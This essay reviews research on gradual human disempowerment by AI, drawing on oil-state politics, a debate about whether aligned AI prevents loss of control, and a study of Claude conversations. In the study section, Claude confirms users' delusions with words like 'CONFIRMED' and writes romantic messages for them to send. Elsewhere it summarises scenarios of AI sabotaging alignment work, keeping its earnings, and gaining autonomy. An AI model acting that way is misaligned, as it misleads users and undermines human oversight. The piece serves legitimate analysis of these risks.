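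Other remedies have the same drawback. A state that regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they see and read. Giving voters more direct control over the state helps whoever is best at shaping voters' opinions.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also argued in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that people who all live on payments from a fixed fund lose when a neighbour gains, which isn't the case when they create their own wealth. He compared them to "a bunch of baby birds cheeping" for food. Each group then has a reason to argue that other ways of life deserve less support. Duvenaud granted that the fund need not be fixed, since people might persuade the government to enlarge it.

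Redistribution would still help, since people with neither wages nor payments would be worse off in every way. But payments restore people's income without restoring their bargaining power, and how much that matters depends on how governments treat people they don't need. Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries "because they've needed us".

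### Governments that live on oil

No government has ever been able to do without people, so the best available test is to look at governments that need them less than usual. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, and few of its people work to produce that income.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a rating that runs from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports had lower ratings five years later, after allowing for their income, earlier rating, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. For a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, the difference was about 1.5 points.

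Oil did more damage in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new field worth $10 billion a year lowered the score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the idea that dependence on people is what counts, because farming employs many people and oil very few. But most of the money from farm exports also goes to private growers rather than the government, and Ross's comparison can't separate the two explanations. He also found that countries which raised more of their revenue through personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. Allowing for this shrank oil's apparent effect by 17 per cent, so the lack of taxation seems to explain some of it but not most. Oil money can also pay for patronage and a larger security force.

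Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for all the lasting differences between countries, in effect comparing each country only with itself over time. Perhaps countries with oil had been autocratic for some other reason.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tested that possibility with data going back to 1800. They followed 53 countries through time, all of which relied on oil or minerals. Democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher in only eight of them. In 19 the two went up together, and the remaining 26 had no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no "resource curse".

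Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, gave two replies using the same data. One is that oil countries should be compared with countries without oil, rather than with their own past. Oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic over the same years, so oil could still have slowed democratisation.

The other reply is that for most of those two centuries governments had very little oil money. No country produced oil in significant quantities before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments across the developing world nationalised their oil. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate between 1940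 and 1980, but after 1980 those without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

I find no better explanation in this literature for why the two sets of results conflict, although Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove nationalisation was the cause.

Oil had little effect on politics until governments received the money directly rather than through their citizens. If AI profits stayed with private firms, as oil profits once stayed with foreign companies, the oil states of the 1980s would be a poorer guide to AI's political effects. Oil's effect was also modest. Andersen and Ross calculate that it accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within the countries that produced it after 1984.

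*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tests the reverse case, using 36 countries whose oil output per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy and competition in elections increased. Some other event that coincided with the peaks could explain these changes, but it would have had to do so in many countries at different times. These countries still remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

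Some experimental evidence also supports one link in the argument, that people who pay for a government expect more from it. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015), a review of the debate, describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. Villagers in a "taxation" condition later monitored their officials more closely, but villagers in a "windfall" condition did not.

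Most of the research is about dictatorships that stay dictatorships. According to *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2024), a giant oil or gas discovery cuts an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 per cent because the money buys weapons, which delays a coup. This explanation has more to do with a ruler's ability to pay for force than with his freedom to ignore taxpayers. Ross reports mixed results on whether oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

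Smith and Waldner are more sceptical in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the last century, and they argue that the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, they suspect that the curse is an illusion even there. Their argument is roughly that, if oil helped some small monarchies become separate countries, the data include those monarchies but leave out similar ones without oil that never became independent. Once they correct for this, oil's effect on the survival of autocracies is negligible.

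Norway is the usual counterexample. It was the sixteenth most oil-reliant country in Ross's 2001 list, just ahead of Iran, and it is a thriving democracy. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 oil countries with weighted combinations of similar countries that had no oil boom. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. This suggests that strong institutions can withstand a large income that doesn't depend on citizens. But most of Norway's economy still depended on its citizens' ordinary work, with fuel exports worth about 13 per cent of GDP in 1995.

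Writers sometimes draw too strong a conclusion from the oil states. *Position* (2026), a different paper from the one at ICML, argues for a tax on AI and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. In a review, Ross has little doubt that Saudi Arabia is far richer than it would have been without oil. Saudis lack political power, but the state spends a good deal on them, which looks much more like relative than absolute disempowerment.

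### Wars, taxes and the vote

A second test of the premise is what happened when governments came to need their people more. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and men for their wars and had to bargain with their subjects to get them. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this account and add that a state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

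In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments raised taxes on the rich most steeply when they conscripted mass armies for the world wars, because people accepted that those who profited at home owed something to those who fought. Extending the vote had raised those taxes much less by itself. Their evidence is about taxes, not political rights, but it supports the idea that ordinary people get better terms when the state needs them for something difficult.

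The bargain doesn't always happen. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in that region had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Harsh taxes caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as countries where investment in education helped bring democracy, but the change took about two generations.

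Slavery is a harder case for the premise. Plantation owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved, and that dependence gave them a reason to use violence to keep those people working. Dependence seems to help people mainly when they can withhold what the powerful want by striking, leaving, or refusing to pay or fight. The premise needs this condition, which Duvenaud's version leaves out.

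MacInnes and colleagues (2024), whose work Kulveit and colleagues summarise, argue that competition between states strongly influences how far those states support human flourishing. Under enough pressure, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". While educated citizens made the strongest armies and economies, states that treated people well had an advantage. A new technology could give that advantage to less equal societies, even if it seemed beneficial at first. A government that wanted to look after its citizens might then be unable to do so and still compete with other states.

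### If nobody needs human work

Oil revenue replaces citizens' taxes but little else that a state needs from them. Even the richest oil state needs people to protect its rulers, staff its ministries and run its hospitals. AI might eventually replace these people too, so evidence from oil states could understate the danger.

In Ross's account, the governments of oil states use low taxes and public spending to head off demands for accountability. Rulers do this when they still fear their people, so if AI-run police made an uprising hopeless, that motive for generosity would weaken too. No oil state has been in this position, and nobody knows whether the spending would continue.

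Duvenaud expects unrest to make things worse. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and plenty of time to block roads, he told Wiblin, a government that tolerated today's level of civil disobedience would collapse, so it would have to restrict people's freedom. Wiblin noticed a tension here, since people would lose their political power because they had become so good at making trouble. The Indonesian experiment hints that people could also lose power without unrest, because they stop watching a government they no longer pay for.

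However, rich democracies already look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners have mostly stopped working and will never fight in a war, yet governments spend heavily on them. They vote, their children care about them, and younger workers expect to be old one day. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and that those workers would object if it abandoned their parents. That is a fair answer, but it implies that affection, voting and a sense of fairness also influence how governments treat people. The evidence supports the claim that dependence has helped make governments serve their people, but not the claim that it is the only reason they do.

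The weaker claim still leaves plenty to worry about, because the other supports have never had to work alone. There would also be less chance to recover if they failed, because the 33 countries that became more democratic did so after their oil had begun to run out, and there is no reason to expect AI to run out in the same way.

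## Would people still lose control if AI systems obeyed them and people owned the capital?

Institutions that no longer needed people's work might still serve the people who owned them. The strongest objection to gradual disempowerment starts from this possibility. The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that if nobody pays AI systems either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human.

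If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies. That would leave them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax it at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

Davidson makes a similar case for culture and the state. AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what sells. In government, he agrees that power could pass from ordinary citizens to a few officials, executives and owners, but he doesn't see how those few would then lose it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would need to reach an agreement, and each could ask a truthful AI whether they were heading for disaster. At worst, they could stay in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and collect the gains later.

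He therefore thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either end with a few people holding power or depend on misaligned AI. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either. He also expects that if the problem develops slowly, people will have time to deal with it as it appears.

### Who gets the 70 per cent?

Suppose AI systems do all the work and earn the whole labour share, 60 per cent of national income. People own the capital, so they receive the other 40 per cent. The government also taxes AI earnings at 50 per cent and gives people the proceeds. People then receive 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 per cent of national income. If the economy had grown tenfold, their income would be seven times today's national income.

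The 70 per cent would not reach everyone equally. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* how unevenly American households owned company shares in 2023. The table is based on the assumptions that all capital is distributed as those shares were and that each household gets the same amount of tax money.

| Households | Share of stocks owned | Income from capital (% of national income) | With tax money added |
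|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 15.6 | 18.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.4 | 15.4 |

The poorer half get 97 per cent of their income from the tax. Stocks are more concentrated than other wealth, so the table overstates this dependence, but perhaps not by much. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to add little to an automated economy.

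So for most people, nearly everything depends on who sets the tax. Jan Kulveit made this point in a reply to Davidson, arguing that property rights and taxes both work only as long as the state enforces them, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since wages also depend on a working state. Another reply was that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

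The calculation also covers a single year. Suppose AI systems can own property, and they save half of their after-tax income while people save a tenth of their income. If the tax also covers the returns on capital the AI systems buy, people's share of capital eventually falls to about 19 per cent. They still receive 54 per cent of national income, but six-sevenths of what they receive then comes from the government, up from three-sevenths at the start. Without the tax, their share of income would shrink towards zero.

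Davidson can fairly ask why anybody would let AI systems own property. Competition doesn't seem to require it, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. One critic suggested that AI systems might not need formal ownership, since they could blur the line between business costs and spending on themselves, which would also make them hard to tax. Davidson found this possibility interesting.

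### Paying for control once, or every year

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reaches much the same conclusion as Davidson but relies less on leaders making agreements. He thinks ordinary selfishness would be enough, because shareholders and board members want to keep their power and will vote for arrangements that let them. Competition may waste resources, but unless it wastes most of them, people will still own what is left.

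A defender of the paper responded with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI compete, and whichever is stronger at the end of the week survives. Team A's people tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's people give the same instruction but add that the people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would win and that its people would no longer be in charge.

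Greenblatt replied that if team B's AI is aligned, it can gather power exactly as team A's does, then let its people decide at the end how to use that power. The AI also has to keep those people alive, but feeding everyone on Earth costs only about 1 per cent of world output. Team B should therefore win almost half the time.

Greenblatt also considered what happens if nobody has solved alignment. Suppose team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind team A to three months ahead, and spends a month on alignment, which gives it an even chance of solving the problem. It still wins only if it starts more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. Its chance of winning with an aligned AI is then 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six. He thought this was bad, but he saw it as a failure to align AI rather than as gradual disempowerment.

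He and his critic disagreed most about whether keeping control of AI sets a developer back once or repeatedly. If both teams double their resources every year and team B loses a single month, it stays about 6 per cent smaller than team A. If it loses a month every year, it is 44 per cent smaller after ten years and keeps falling further behind. A one-off setback is plausible if an aligned AI can pass its alignment on to its successors, but the setback recurs if each new generation needs long checks that a reckless rival skips.

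Another participant pointed out that people want more than food, and that a country paying for its citizens' comfort might lose to one that spent everything on power. Greenblatt still thought the cost would be small. But he added that his argument should not reassure the typical person, because he claimed only that some people would keep control and could cheaply support the rest.

### The landowners who missed the Industrial Revolution

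In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that owning capital today is a poor guarantee of owning it in the future. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landed aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled politics. It should have been in the best position to pay for the factories, railways and canals, but within 100 to 200 years it had become at best a minor force.

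Millidge argues that this happened partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land gave steady returns, whereas a successful factory could pay for the next one, so industrialists who started with a small loan overtook families with large estates. Aristocrats could have tried to buy a share of everything, but most of the growth was in new firms that outsiders found hard to judge or invest in. Owners also often have little control over their companies' managers, who know far more about the business.

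Millidge adds that in a fast-growing economy, the original owners' share can shrink quickly even if newcomers capture little of the new value. If existing owners capture 99 per cent of the value in each round of growth and newcomers get the rest, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. He thinks the real figure is probably below 50 per cent, in which case their share falls below 1 per cent after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The original owners may still get richer, and Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks.

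One reader of the essay on LessWrong replied that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, and another answered that most of the nobility is gone. A more serious objection is that the industrialists had their own ambitions and kept their profits. If AI is well aligned, and competitive with AI that isn't, the right comparison is an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who owned a certain share of the capital also had the same share of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats could easily have found the best factories and controlled the managers.

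That objection works, because Millidge's argument is about independent AI agents that build up their own capital. He concedes that there is little direct economic reason to build them instead of obedient ones, though he fears that economic pressure will slowly give AI more autonomy. His argument is more convincing about people who lack access to the best investments. When Davidson's critics discussed this, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Those who could might pull far ahead of everyone else even if every AI were obedient.

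### Obedient to whom?

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit also questions whether a few dozen people control large states and companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution. An AI that works for the US government might serve the state as a whole, and officials would then merely approve its decisions. Or it might serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and the state and its citizens would resist that.

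He illustrates the difference between formal and real power with Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs in about the thirteenth century. The king once had a good deal of say over taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he no longer decides what happens to the money. People could likewise receive 70 per cent of national income on paper and have little influence over how anyone raised or used it.

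One reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to the others. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender elsewhere. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing its power, but it is poor evidence that this happens peacefully.

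Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the change coming and give the AI different goals, and why an AI that served the state would neglect the state's formal duty to protect its people. Kulveit's answer depends on institutions having interests that differ from their stated purposes. They often do. For example, a ministry may protect its budget. But an AI that followed the stated purpose might be less inclined to do that than the ministry's current staff.

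Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about whether people who get what they ask for are in control. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AI to five-year-olds with their parents. Parents can change what a child wants, often just by explaining consequences or suggesting something new. If the child inherited a fortune and everyone obeyed her, the adults around her would still largely decide what she asked for. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that shaped their wishes. One response was that many of those owners would be shareholders in companies competing to produce the most effective clickbait, as people already are.

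David Duvenaud thinks that property would be most at risk once resources ran short. He told Wiblin that people might enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. After the economy had doubled enough times, land or energy would become scarce again. A family living on an acre might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of artificial minds that others found more deserving. The family would legally own the acre but would not be producing anything or deciding how the economy ran. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent for ever. He thought it plausible that they could, but worried about how vulnerable they would be.

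### How good would the alignment have to be?

Kulveit and Davidson mean different things by aligned AI. Kulveit means AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen with such AI. If "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he would agree with Davidson that the danger was gone. Davidson thinks the lower standard is enough to make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

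An obedient AI can help its owner give up control if the owner chooses to. One critic of Davidson imagined people accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. People who refuse such deals might lose ground to those who accept, and have to accept one to keep up. In the exchange with Greenblatt, the paper's defender described an AI that truthfully offers to build a successor which will win the competition but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. An owner facing ruin may accept. If the owner accepts ten such offers, the chance that every successor is aligned is about 35 per cent.

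Davidson doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would help make their successors better aligned. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the problem would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

Davidson then tried to build the best case against his own view. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs compete. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, so companies stop offering truthful AI. To stay competitive, everyone relies on AI systems that give their owners a tiny part of what they produce and use more than 99 per cent for ends no human values. Leaders can't agree to stop, partly because no country will let a rival's AI inspect its systems closely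 enough to check that it is keeping a promise. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes on that scale unlikely.

The story is coherent but, as Davidson points out, it depends on AI being misaligned. When he tried to tell it with alignment solved, he had to suppose that companies could make truthful AI but chose not to sell it, and had deceived themselves so thoroughly that they didn't use it either. That seems possible for a while, but it is harder to believe that every company and government would go without truthful AI for decades, because organisations gain a lot from accurate advice.

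### The intelligence curse

Ordinary people would be in a weak position even if Davidson's objection succeeds. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) is about that position. Its title adapts the name of the resource curse of oil-funded states. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect governments to stop investing in people whose work they don't need, but in their account human elites can remain fully in control.

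Drago and Laine argue that the government will have lost its reason to pay for schools, even though parents may well want human teachers. This is their answer to the common objection that people will always prefer a human for some jobs. Companies also won't always need the public as customers. An owner who wants to settle Mars can buy from mining, energy and robot firms, which buy from each other. This is Scott Alexander's closed loop with a person as the final buyer, so someone could deliberately create it.

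Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. A government that came to depend on a few AI companies might hesitate to tax them for a basic income, because their growth would also keep the country ahead of its rivals.

They support this with examples of technology changing who holds power. Bronze weapons were very effective, but the metal was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could have them. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and inequality fell. The examples don't show that rulers who need nobody will be cruel. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person but treated their people very differently.

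Keeping people comfortable might become extremely cheap. In an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine imagined American billionaires giving 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad. After 16 doublings of that wealth, the gift would be worth $500,000 for every person on Earth. If fortunes doubled every few months, this would take only a few years. But people's comfort would then depend on the generosity of the donors and their successors.

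### Would wages and wide ownership survive?

So far, wages have limited how much of national income goes to owners of capital. Trammell and Patel explain this with hammers. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer is worth less than the first two, while a worker is worth more when there are plenty of hammers. When the rich accumulate more capital, returns on it fall and wages rise. In developed countries this has helped keep capital's share of income between 20 and 40 per cent. Once robots can do everything hands can, extra capital stays useful, and the share going to its owners rises towards 100 per cent.

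In a model by Restrepo (2025), wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same work, which could be high or low in absolute terms, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Korinek and Suh's simulations inspired the graph of wages rising and then collapsing, but they also show that wages may keep rising if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do.

*Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), also considers how well workers cooperate. In its worked example, six coders who are poor at writing each earn 1.49 times the cost of running one AI copy. When six writers who are poor at coding join the market, the two groups form mixed firms and everyone earns 4.13 times that cost, although nobody has become more skilled. Teams of people with complementary skills can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person.

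Firms in the example can't grow indefinitely, because coordinating more people takes more effort. The best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1, where *y* measures how well its members coordinate. For the human specialists *y* is 0.75, so the best size is six. At 0.9 it would be between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it would be 174. Once *y* passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. If AI reaches that point, large AI-heavy firms can suddenly drive out human ones after a period when employment hardly changed. Imas and colleagues present this as a scenario, not a forecast, and say that AI agents still coordinate fairly badly. The model concerns firm size and pay, but who owned the shares would matter more in an economy of a few giant firms.

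Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated if governments do nothing. The rich save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000. Trammell and Patel also cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, combining their underused labour with imported machines. Countries' relative incomes would then roughly reflect how much capital each started with.

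Redistribution would become easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But investors can move capital, and they can move it faster when returns are higher. If they respond to a tax by putting all new investment in another country, that country will hold twice as much of their capital after around a decade at a 5 per cent annual return, but within a year at 100 per cent. Taxing capital would then require an agreement between countries that each had a strong reason to cheat.

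Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive all this. They suggest that people may keep some real power as long as they can do serious damage, even if nobody needs their work. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that weapons that kill people pose little threat to a state run by machines. If the threat did work, it would give the state a reason to want fewer people moving about freely. This reply is strong, and it leaves nothing obvious to guarantee the tax.

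Kulveit objects more generally that such models take secure property, human consumers and stable human wishes for granted. If a conclusion needs ten independent assumptions and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6 per cent. That figure is too pessimistic here because the assumptions are linked. A state able to enforce property rights, for instance, could probably collect taxes too. But the models describe what would happen to owners' incomes if ownership lasted, and can't establish that it would.

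### Is losing control bad in itself?

Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI could be better on every count. He compares human decision-makers in such a world to ten-year-olds with serious responsibilities, and thinks that refusing to hand over could be "a grave mistake". Handing over might even give people more of what they want, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate. But patients have good evidence that surgeons are competent and can usually change their minds before the operation, so Davidson's case requires similar conditions for handing decisions to AI.

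In a comment on Millidge's essay, Matthew Barnett agreed that people would probably lose their dominance but argued that a peaceful decline need not be bad. His example was the aristocracy, whose decline was good for most people, including many aristocrats. If sophisticated AI systems matter morally, he suggested, sharing the future with them could resemble letting children grow up and take over. His post *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* describes a peaceful outcome in which humans and AI systems share power and both benefit.

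Davidson's argument is about AI that serves people, so little of it applies if alignment fails. Barnett's can apply to AI systems with their own aims, but only if their lives matter. The decline of the aristocracy was good because the people who gained from it could enjoy better lives, but if nothing in the machine economy is conscious, nobody gains from the decline of humans.

One reader asked whether Barnett was recommending surrender in advance to whoever takes over. The reader argued that anyone can approve of a takeover by adopting the winner's values beforehand, but that this doesn't make the winner care about the losers. Another pointed to how people treat animals that can't defend themselves. Barnett's proposal specifies that the transition would be peaceful and lawful, so these replies challenge his confidence that it would remain so more than they challenge his ethics.

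In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that people should keep control for now, and that they can create a future full of artificial minds later if they come to think it would be wonderful. He thought it would be very strange if people died out by accident and the result happened to be a future they would have endorsed. Wiblin replied that the outcome could still be good if some things are valuable whatever people think, or if AI systems have experiences and preferences of their own. In that case, waiting for people to decide would leave AI systems worse off.

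## Is human decision-making being displaced now?

People can hand a task to AI and keep control of it. For example, a hospital manager might use AI to do most of the work of drawing up the nurses' rota. She keeps control because she decides what a good rota is (say, nobody works more than three nights running), can tell whether this week's version is good, and can discard it and write another.

Her position could weaken even if the software did no more than it does now. She might start to accept whatever targets came with it. The rota might become so closely tied to automated plans for operating theatres and ambulances that she could no longer tell a good rota from a bad one. Or the last colleague who could write one by hand might retire, leaving her with no alternative to the software's version. Evidence of displacement would therefore show people losing the ability to set aims, judge results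 or reverse decisions. Figures on how many people use AI are much easier to find, but they don't measure that loss.

### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what happens to individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

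They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or they might be short of time and send a public comment written by the AI that doesn't reflect their view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a driver who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

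A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for each kind of distortion. A doctor has similar potential to distort a patient's choices, because she controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but she may still serve the patient well.

AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical requests, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Software then grouped similar cases and summarised them. The rates below are approximate shares of all conversations, taken from Anthropic's summary of the study.

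| Potential to distort | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

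Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million assistant conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. The risk also varies by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and cited technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. People mostly asked for this kind of help and rarely pushed back. According to Anthropic's summary, they gave up their judgement voluntarily and Claude went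 along with it.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and their actions in 0.018 per cent. They found no such signs for value judgements. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always return to say so.

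The ratings are rough. More than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. One category, meant for users who treated Claude as their master, included some who made Claude call them master. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise, and the data cover only one company's users in a single week.

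### Users liked these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

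Thumbs-up ratings are therefore a proxy with much the same weakness as viewing time, since they can rise with something that people later regret. Sharma and colleagues checked whether this carries over into training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw an assistant into taking over, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them using scores from a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. So this reward model didn't push the assistant towards taking over, as raw user ratings might have done, but it didn't correct the problem either.

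To look for a trend, they classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. People were discussing personal subjects more, but the share also rose within those subjects. The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 and continued for several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, people may have sent fewer complaints about them, making personal conversations a larger part of the sample. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

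### From one user to a society

Sharma and colleagues suggest how bad advice about something as personal as a love affair could lead to people losing control of an economy. They argue that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. For example, some charities might let AI write their grant applications, which drift away from what the staff care about but score well with funders. Those charities would get the money and the others would shrink. Funded charity work would soon reflect people's values less well than it used to, even though a person signed every application.

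Distorted choices can also build up in one person's life. Someone who takes a job because of bad advice makes their next decisions while working in that job, among the people they meet there.

This is a sensible account of how the two problems might connect, but the study doesn't test it. The study covers single conversations, not organisations, and many of its worst cases involve partners and families. Sharma and colleagues accept that the societal problem is more permanent and could happen with or without the personal one. A person might understand the world perfectly and know what they value, yet have no influence because no employer or government needs them. Low rates of personal distortion are therefore only slightly reassuring about institutions.

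### Pay and hiring

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on institutions needing human work, and the labour share roughly measures how much of the economy's income pays for that work. In American business outside farming, the labour share was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). On another measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of all domestic income in the same quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

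AI can't explain most of this fall. The business measure peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). So roughly 9 to 12 of the 13.5 points lost since the peak had gone before chatbots were widely used. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but the figures don't isolate its effect.

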